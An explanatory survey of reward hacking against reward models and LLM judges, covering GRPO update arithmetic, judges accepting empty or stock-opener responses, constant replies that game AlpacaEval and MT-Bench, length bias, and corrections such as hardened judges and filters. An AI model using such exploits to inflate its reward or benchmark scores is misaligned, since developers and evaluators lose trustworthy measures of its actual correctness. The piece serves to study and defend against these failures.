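# Reward hacking of reward models and LLM judges, and whether it depends on the right answer

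## What does it mean for a score to depend on the truth?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system raises the score used to train it without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. A large language model first learns to continue text, and developers then train it further to give useful answers. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is often another trained model, and it makes mistakes. When it gives a bad answer a high score, training can make the language model produce similar answers more often.

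Some of the resulting exploits seem as if they would work on any question, since a stock opening phrase or a longer explanation can accompany a right answer as easily as a wrong one. If exploits raise the score whatever the correct answer is, then measuring how much a score depends on the truth might distinguish hacking from real improvement. But "independent of the truth" can mean at least three different things.

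### Training against a grader

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), into four steps. First, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Second, the grader gives each response a reward. Third, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so each response is judged only relative to the others. Fourth, it adjusts the policy to make above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less probable.

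Suppose the group has eight responses, as in Fetanat (2026), *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, and the grader gives three of them a reward of 1 for acceptance and the other five a reward of 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each accepted response gets a weight of about +1.29 in the update and each rejected one about −0.77. If the grader had accepted all eight, every weight would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. The correct answer affects these weights only through the reward. If one of the three accepted responses is wrong, the update reinforces it with the same weight as the other two.

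Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It limits how strongly training can optimise against the grader, but it contains no information about which answers are right. A simpler way to use a grader is best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n responses and the one with the highest score is kept. This involves no training, but it favours responses that the grader overrates, much as training does.

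### Kinds of grader

Ground truth is the correct answer, or the result of a check that determines whether a response is correct without the grader. Some graders are ordinary programs that use it directly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors and sorts graders by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and match it against a key. Execution-based checkers run a program against tests, or pass a proof to proof-checking software. These programs make mistakes too. For example, a checker that matches strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

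A learned grader is a trained model whose score serves as the reward, and it comes in two main forms. A reward model learns from preferences. People, or another model, pick the better of two responses, and developers fit the reward model so that differences in its scores predict those choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that response y beats response y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))),

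where r is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 points predicts that y wins about 88% of the time. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as lossy compression. Human judgments about honesty, tone and usefulness collapse into one number, and a valid proof and a fabricated argument may end up with the same one.

The other form is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses. A reference-based judge sees the question, the response and the correct answer, while a reference-free judge sees only the first two. Judges can also follow a rubric, a written list of criteria, which makes them usable for essays or medical advice, where no answer key exists. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it has replaced conventional reward models with a rubric-guided judge for tasks that are hard to verify.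 The same network serves as both policy and judge, and DeepSeek trains it for both jobs. The company calls the resulting scores highly robust, though the policy and judge presumably share some misconceptions.

### The score as a proxy

Whatever its form, the grader's score is a proxy: developers optimize it because they cannot optimize the thing they care about. Measuring the damage is expensive if people must supply the true verdicts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost by letting a large reward model stand in for the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and Gao and colleagues then optimized responses against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. For best-of-n selection the gold score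 followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that vary with the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. Beyond that point, more optimization makes the responses worse.

A reward model trained on more preference data can withstand more optimization, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a law for this and find that it fits experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, the data can't support the extra optimization. Doubling the gain that the data can support therefore requires raising M to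 about its fourth power.

Reward hacking is raising the grader's score without improving, or while worsening, what the grader's designers wanted the score to measure. Formal definitions tend to be narrower. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite order. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks that above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although cleaning those two rooms is worth twice as much to the owner. If every policy that chooses its actions with some randomness is allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that score every policy the same and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

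Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find this too strict to be useful. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy, and they define hacking as optimization that leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people usually drive. A policy that optimized it blocked the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The definition usefully excludes proxies that were never any good, but it also excludes an important case, a policy whose score doubles while its accuracy stays the same. That policy has not fallen below its base policy, so only the broader wording counts it as hacking.

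### Three claims in one phrase

A person who calls reward hacking "independent of the truth" may be talking about an exploit, a grader or a policy.

A feature of a response is a truth-independent exploit if it raises the score by about as much when the answer is wrong as when it is right. Testing for one requires the average scores of right and wrong answers, each with and without the feature, to compare how much the feature raises the score in each case.

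A grader's score no longer depends on the truth when someone who learns that the grader accepted a response learns nothing about whether the response is correct. This need not involve any particular feature.

As a claim about a policy, it means that the model's statements no longer follow what the model knows. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom bullshit was speech without regard for truth, and they make it measurable. They put a multiple-choice question to the model and read off the probability it gives to a statement, which they treat as its belief. They also record whether the model asserts the statement in its actual reply. Their Bullshit Index is

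1 − |correlation between belief and assertion|

over many such cases. Near 0, assertions track beliefs, and near 1 they do not. The absolute value means that a model that systematically asserts the opposite of what it believes also gets an index near 0. That fits Frankfurt's idea, since a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth.

### The arithmetic of a verdict

The claim about the grader has a simple algebra. Take a grader that either accepts or rejects. Let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, let a be the false-positive rate (the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts), and let b be the false-negative rate (the share of correct responses that it rejects). The expected verdict is then

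a + (1 − a − b) × c.

A wrong response has an expected verdict of a, and a correct one has 1 − b. The expected verdict is therefore a for every response, plus 1 − a − b if the response is correct, so only the second term depends on the truth. That term is the grader's discrimination, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. As Rad and colleagues explain, a value of 1 means a perfect grader, 0 means an uninformative verdict, and a negative value means the grader favours wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the group average, so the constant a cancels out of the update and learning depends on the discrimination.

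The formula always holds for averages over a given batch of responses. It holds for individual responses only if the grader's chance of error depends only on whether the response is correct, as Gupta and Joshi assume when they state it. An exploit breaks that assumption, because the chance of error then also depends on whether the response contains the exploit. The rates a and b therefore depend on both the grader and the responses it grades, so they can change during training even if the grader does not.

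The same rates give the judge–truth gap, which is the share of responses that the grader accepts minus the share that are correct. If p is the policy's accuracy, the grader accepts p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a of all responses, and subtracting p leaves

gap = (1 − p) × a − p × b.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses this gap as its main measure of a judge's over-reporting. Computing the gap requires a held-out answer check, which compares responses with the correct answer. Neither the grader nor the policy has access to this check, and it is used only for measurement. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong responses.

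Consider 100 responses, of which 40 are correct both before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted (of 40) | 36 | 38 |
| Wrong responses accepted (of 60) | 12 | 54 |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Share accepted | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.08 | 0.52 |

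A developer who looked only at the reward curve would see acceptance rise from 48% to 92% and might think the model had improved. Before training, 36 of the 48 accepted responses were correct, or 75%. After training, 38 of the 92 accepted responses were correct, or about 41%, which is barely better than the 40% expected from picking responses at random.

In this example the two measures lead to the same conclusion, but they don't always. A judge that accepts 40 of the 100 responses at random will on average accept 16 correct ones and 24 wrong ones. Its gap and discrimination are both zero. Conversely, suppose the judge keeps its original error rates while the questions become so hard that only 5 responses in 100 are correct. The discrimination is still 0.70, but the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.185 because there are more wrong answers to accept.

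A score can also rise without any hacking. Fetanat trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with each of five rewards, two of which came from LLM judges, and then graded every trained model with all five scorers. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts passed. Every trained model improved by 28 to 33 percentage points under every scorer, and for any one model the five estimates of the gain differed by at most 1.1 points. The judge-trained models therefore also improved under exact matching. One likely reason is that all the scorers were given the reference answer.

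### Quality, bonus and noise

Many graders return a number instead of a verdict. For these, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias bonus + noise.

They define hacking as a rise in the average bonus while average true quality stays level or falls. To observe it, they build the bias themselves. A second judge checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds a fixed bonus to the first judge's score whenever it finds that feature. The bonus is the same whether the response is good or bad, so the exploit is truth-independent by construction. For an ordinary judge, treating the score as quality plus bonus may be too simple. If self-praise raised the scores of weak answers more than those of strong ones, the equation would also need an interaction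 term between quality and bonus.

Gao and colleagues work out what happens when the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected true quality of a response rises with its score, at a rate equal to the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. With equal variances, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so the score overstates the improvement. Because expected quality still rises, noise of this kind cannot explain the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues measured, but a bonus that the policy can learn to trigger can. If a response gains 0.5 points for self-praise and loses 0.3 because the praise has pushed out something useful, its score still goes up by 0.2, and training will favour the worse response.

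The additive picture also shows that an exploit's effect can be independent of the truth on one scale but not on another. Suppose a judge scores answers out of 10 and accepts any that score at least 6. Correct answers get 7, wrong answers get 4, and a confident opening adds 2 to either. The opening raises both scores equally, to 9 and 6, but it changes the accept-or-reject decision only for the wrong answers, because the correct ones were already passing. Any claim that an exploit helps right and wrong answers equally should therefore specify the scale.

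### How the claims come apart

In that imaginary case, the discrimination of the verdicts falls from 1 to 0, but the numerical scores still put every correct answer three points above every wrong one. Once the policy opens every response with the same confident phrase, the bonus cancels out when responses in a group are compared, and the scores are as informative as before. So an exploit can be truth-independent while the grader's scores still depend on the truth.

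A grader can also lose its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones without any such exploit. Zhou trained policies on grade-school mathematics against a reference-free judge, using the same model as policy and judge. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91, and its discrimination (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The true-positive rate therefore stayed at about 0.96, and the loss came from accepting more wrong answers. Zhou looked for surface tricks and found that the wrong answers the judge now accepted were shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic. Nothing in them resembles a phrase that could be added to a correct answer to raise its score. However, the acceptance rate for correct answers could rise by only about four percentage points, so acceptance rates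 cannot show whether whatever made the errors convincing would have helped correct answers too.

A model's statements can match its beliefs or diverge from them whether or not the judge's scores depend on the truth. Liang and colleagues studied a shopping assistant trained for user satisfaction. After training, the association between the facts the assistant had and the claims it made fell from 0.575 to 0.269, where 1 is perfect. They attribute the drop mainly to changes in the model's claims, since its measured beliefs did not degrade to match. A judge can still discriminate perfectly between such a model's right and wrong answers. If a model answers "yes" nine times in ten whatever it believes, a judge with the answer key can mark every response correctly. Conversely, a model may report its beliefs faithfully, be mistaken in most of them, and face a judge that accepts everything. Its Bullshit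 Index is then low because it says what it believes, while the judge's discrimination is zero. The same model could also open each answer with a phrase that earns a bonus, without weakening the link between its statements and its beliefs.

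## Can a response with no answer in it earn reward?

A response that contains no answer is the simplest test of whether a grader's score depends on the correct answer, because such a response is wrong whatever the correct answer is. A reference-based judge, which is given the correct answer, should therefore always reject it. Many of these judges sometimes accept one, and some policies have learned to exploit this.

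### Policies that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 30,000 questions. The judge, a larger model from the same family called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given each question, the smaller model's response and the reference answer, and replied yes or no. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its responses contained only the same two-word heading, which announced a thought process. Twelve similar openers made up most of the rest. The judge passed about 90% of these outputs.

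Almost none of the responses were correct, so the judge–truth gap was about 0.9, the same as the false-positive rate. The judge's discrimination on these outputs cannot be calculated, because there were no correct responses from which to estimate a true-positive rate. A developer who relied on discrimination could not have measured it once training had failed completely.

That was a single run. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a much smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, ten times with different random seeds. They used GRPO on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for secondary-school students. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was again given the reference answer. Each run produced 8,000 outputs, and they called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten when they repeated the experiment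 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Across all 20 runs, the judge accepted 13,190 wrong outputs, 88% of which were completely empty.

The runs behind these totals differed widely. The threshold of 200 is only 2.5% of a run's outputs, so a "collapse" here can be much milder than the one Zhao and colleagues saw. One GSM8K run accounted for 5,629 of the false positives, more than 40% of the total, and by the end its policy was writing nothing. The other two collapsed GSM8K runs had 275 and 236, and their policies were still writing 30 to 40 words per response.

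A policy that starts giving empty responses may keep giving them, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of empty responses that the judge accepts alike. But shrinking outputs don't prove that the judge is rewarding empty responses. A small policy can apparently drift towards them even when they earn almost no reward. Li and colleagues also trained policies against a version of the same judge that they had fine-tuned to reject empty responses. None of those 20 runs collapsed, and on MATH the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. In two of the ten MATH runs, however, the outputs still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average.

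A stronger policy relied less on the judge's mistakes. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge, Li and colleagues counted 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below their threshold. The larger policy solved more of the problems, so it could earn more reward from correct answers.

### Which judges accept an empty response?

After their failed run, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content, including blanks, punctuation marks and short openers in four languages. They paired each response with questions from five datasets, three of them mathematical. Every response was wrong, so the share that a judge accepted is its false-positive rate. The last column below gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, which tests how well judges compare responses with a reference answer.

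| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 79.95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.30% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.15% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.00% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.65% |
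| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.70% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.15% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.45% |

Developers fine-tuned Omni-Judge, General-Verifier, Multi-sub RM and the two Master-RMs to check answers, and the other judges are general-purpose models. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to whether it will accept a response with no answer in it. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94% of the time on VerifyBench but accepted two-thirds of the responses that contained no answer. General-Verifier was the least accurate judge in the table but had a lower average false-positive rate than GPT-4o.

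All these judges had the correct answer. An older result concerns judges that compare two responses without it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", which return the same reply to every prompt, on three popular benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares each entry's responses to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. One constant reply achieved a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for the judge's preference for longer responses, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry at the time. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

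Other constant replies with no answer, which contained only self-praise or a request for a high rating, won less than 1% of the comparisons. The successful reply disrupted how the judge read the evaluation prompt, as the researchers had designed it to do. No policy learned it in training, so the result is weak evidence about what replies reinforcement learning would produce.

### Why would a judge accept nothing?

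Zhao and colleagues suggest that some judges solve the question themselves. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes compared the reference answer with its own solution, instead of with the response as instructed. A judge that does this and gets the right answer would accept any response, though its verdict would still depend on the correct answer.

The researchers offer self-solving as a hypothesis about large judges, and it would explain the rise in false positives among the largest Qwen2.5 models. In that family, false positives were rare at 0.5 billion parameters, where the judge barely agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. They were common at 1.5 to 3 billion, less common at 7 to 14 billion, and common again at 32 and 72 billion.

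As a partial test, Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also be causing false positives there. The researchers recommend leaving out the question when grading mathematics, but warn that in other subjects a judge often needs it to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

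Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues had each judge do this five times and took the majority verdict. Qwen2.5-7B's false-positive rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, as one would expect if reasoning gives a judge more chance to solve the problem itself. But Llama-3-8B's rate on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%.

The results by difficulty also fit the hypothesis only partly. A judge that compares the reference with its own solution should accept fewer empty responses when the problem is too hard for it. GPT-4o did, accepting 21.5% on GSM8K and 3.6% on AIME, an American math competition with much harder problems. But Llama-3-70B's rate rose from 83.4% to 89.1%, although it could probably solve few of the AIME problems, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 4.7% to 28.2%.

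Li and colleagues found a clearer case of a judge supplying the answer. All five of their training runs with General-Verifier as the reward collapsed, and about half of the outputs in each run were false positives. When a response broke off early or contained no answer, the verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response. Its default prompt includes an instruction not to solve the question.

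Another likely reason is that an empty response contains nothing that conflicts with the reference. Li and colleagues assembled large collections of short strings that judges tend to accept. When a string replaced the whole response, judges from the Qwen family and Google's Gemma family accepted at least one on 79% to 100% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. When the researchers added the strings to a wrong answer, the figure was at most 23%. These judges are evidently better at noticing a wrong answer than a missing one, so a policy could not rely on such a string to get any wrong answer accepted. Llama-based judges were more vulnerable to strings added to a wrong answer, and Omni-Judge accepted at least one such combination on 58% of prompts.

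### Does the grader use the question?

In mathematics, a judge with a reference answer can grade a response without seeing the question, but a reward model has no reference and needs the question to establish what the response was supposed to answer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that estimate whether a mathematical solution is correct. They left the solutions unchanged and either removed the question, swapped it for the question belonging to a different solution, or replaced its numbers with random ones.

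Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Swapping questions changed them more, and changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues also used the altered scores for best-of-n selection. The results below are average accuracies, in percent, on four mathematics benchmarks. One of the two Llama reward models scores the whole solution, and the other scores its steps.

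| Policy and reward model | No selection | Question shown | Question removed | Questions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B (best of 16) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B (best of 16) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B whole-solution (best of 8) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B stepwise (best of 8) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

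Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend mostly on whether a solution is coherent and little on the problem. The Qwen results seem to support this only weakly. Removing the question lowered the gain from selection by 0.4 points or less, but the whole gain was only two or three points. For the weaker Llama policy, selection with the whole-solution model added 10.4 points, and removing the question lowered that gain by 3.0 points.

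The swapped questions are better evidence. A reward model that ignored the question would choose the same solutions whichever question it was given, yet swapping the questions eliminated the entire gain for the Llama policy. These reward models do use the question when they have one, at least to check that it matches the solution. Without it, they can still detect many bad solutions, probably because a solution usually repeats the important numbers and its arithmetic can be checked on its own. Such a check would miss a coherent solution to a misread problem, which is one way a wrong answer can be persuasive.

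Showing a judge the question can even make it less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), removing the question raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790, although the paper had predicted a drop of at least 0.10. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct responses the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. Discrimination, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, doubled from 0.29 to 0.58.

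### Hardened judges, newer judges and simple filters

Zhao and colleagues trained the Master-RMs to reject empty responses. They added 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, each new example containing only the first sentence of a model's solution and a label marking it as wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on this data. The training data contained none of the ten test responses, yet the models' average false-positive rates on those responses were 0.1% and 0.8%. The judges also remained accurate on ordinary answers. On 500 hand-graded responses, the 7-billion-parameter version matched the researchers' grades as closely as GPT-4o did.

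The added examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the original 160,000 examples, and its average rate was already 1.1%, down from 12.6% for the starting model. The extra examples helped more with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Gupta and Joshi point out that Master-RM was tested only on fixed responses, with no policy training against it. The hardened judge in Li and colleagues' experiments did prevent collapse in training, but a new search then found 3,954 new strings, and at least one of them got past the judge on about 10% of prompts.

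Some recent judges reject nearly all such responses without special hardening. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested 14 kinds of empty or meaningless response on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B (2026) accepted one kind on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4% and the rest never. xVerify, a small model that specialises in checking answers, accepted no kind on more than 0.4% of problems. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) rejected almost everything except one response, which it accepted on 84.7% of problems. An average over many test responses would make this judge look fairly safe, but a policy can earn reward with just one that works. The paper tested open models small enough to run on a single GPU alongside training, so it doesn't show how well the largest proprietary judges would do.

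Policies may also rarely produce such responses. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 in 174,760 outputs from their 1.5-billion-parameter starting policy, and had to add examples to its fine-tuning data before any run exploited them. The runs that collapsed for Zhao and for Li did so without added examples, so how often a policy produces an exploit by chance clearly varies.

A simple program can catch responses with no answer when a policy produces them. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules that flag a response only if one of the known patterns dominates it and it contains neither a final answer nor any real mathematical work. The rules caught all 6,123 examples in a labelled collection and flagged none of 12,500 genuine reference solutions. They also matched the human labels on all 150 policy outputs that two annotators checked. None of these checks requires the correct answer. A policy could evade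 the rules by adding any wrong answer, but a reference-based judge could then compare that answer with the key.

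## How much reward can length and layout earn on their own?

A judge that has the reference answer should reject an empty response, and a short program can catch one without knowing the answer. Neither helps when a policy has only made an answer longer or added headings and bold text. Some of the reward for these changes may be deserved, because people often want detail and clear structure. But a policy can make them to any answer, right or wrong, so they also look like truth-independent exploits.

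### When length was the only reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from training against a reward model came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO, in three settings with different sources of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, which uses technical questions from Stack Exchange, the answer with more upvotes counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in a conversation, and for one of them it was told, for example, to be unhelpful.

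Responses grew longer in all three settings. To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers grouped responses from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and measured the rise in average reward within each bin. The weighted average of those rises is the reward gain at fixed length.

| Setting | Average tokens before and after | Total reward gain | Gain at fixed length | Share of total |
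|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because response lengths before and after training barely overlapped. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average length to 120 tokens, the share was 15%. Stack's starting responses were already close to the maximum length, so its policy could gain less reward by writing more.

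Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and trained on the reward

1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A response earns 1 if it hits the target and less the further it is from it. The formula ignores both the question and the words of the answer, so this reward is independent of the truth by construction. To evaluate the resulting policies, the researchers used simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which chose between each policy's responses and those of the starting model. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

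| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 responses, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the measured improvement. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may prefer long responses, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight responses produced longer text than training on the length-only reward did, but it won less often. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy wrote longer responses by being more descriptive.

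A reward that ignores the truth can therefore lead to responses that these annotators consider better, though nobody measured factual accuracy. In this experiment, the learned reward models achieved little more than a length target did, but this does not mean the longer responses were worthless.

The preference data favoured longer responses only slightly. The longer response was preferred in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, 60% of Stack comparisons and 63% of RLCD comparisons. But the reward models learned little from most examples. The longer response had won in most of the comparisons they predicted confidently and correctly, and had lost in most of those they got confidently wrong. Because length is easy to learn, the models' scores favoured longer responses much more strongly than the data did.

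### Newer reward models can penalize length

Developers have since tried to train this preference out. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each GSM8K problem, they collected a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average, respectively). They then had a language model rewrite the correct solution to be longer, at 477 words on average. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

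| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it scored the right one higher 84% of the time when that one was longer. It would presumably have favored a longer wrong solution about as often. The four newer models had the opposite problem. They more often scored a short wrong solution above a right one when the right one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for length.

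The experiment had no verbose wrong solutions, so it can't show whether the penalty for wordiness is the same for right and wrong solutions.

On other material, longer responses still tend to get higher scores from the newer models. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.37 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool responses to many prompts, so part of the correlation may come from prompts that attract both longer responses and higher scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation, in absolute value, of 0.316 across five reward models when responses to different AlpacaEval prompts are pooled, and 0.10 when only responses to the same prompt are compared.

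GRPO and best-of-n selection both compare responses to the same prompt, so a policy can exploit only the correlation between length and reward within prompts. For these models, the pooled figure probably overstates how much reward a policy could gain by writing more.

### Should the correlation be zero?

Removing all correlation between reward and length may overcorrect for length bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), who propose a correction in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, concede that human preferences may depend on length. People tend to rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and sometimes they explicitly ask for more detail. A reward model that matched these preferences perfectly would give longer responses higher scores on average.

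Fein and colleagues have a narrower goal, which is that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one. This suits mathematics, where a solution can be lengthened without changing its result. It is harder to apply to essays or medical advice, where the extra text may be what makes a response better.

In principle, knowing which answers are correct could help separate padding from useful detail. Padding should raise the score by about the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong, but a fuller explanation of a wrong answer gives a careful grader more errors to find. If added length raises scores equally for right and wrong answers, the grader is probably rewarding length itself.

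### What corrections achieve

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each additional token. When Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty, training failed to raise the reward in two of their three settings. They also balanced the preference data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward but left the reward model only 52.6% accurate, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing succeeded only on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter responses than the starting model and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons.

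In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a second, much smaller reward model alongside the main one. They added noise to its input to obscure the meaning, so that it would learn simple patterns such as length and leave the main model to learn the rest. They then used only the main model as the reward. In one comparison, the average length of the policy's outputs fell from 689 to 586 with almost no loss of reward, and human annotators gave the method a 57% win rate against ordinary PPO. The researchers say the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

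Zhao, Cai and colleagues argue that a straight line is a poor model of length bias. In their data, the reward model's score rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. They train a small network to predict the score from length alone, then retrain the reward model so that its scores no longer correlate with the prediction. The table shows how this correction changed the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

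| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, although the corrected model made quite different mistakes, so accuracy alone would not have shown the bias or its removal. In best-of-8 selection, the corrected reward model chose responses averaging 125 tokens instead of 148, and their win rate, adjusted for the judge's own preference for length, rose from 68.3% to 72.6%.

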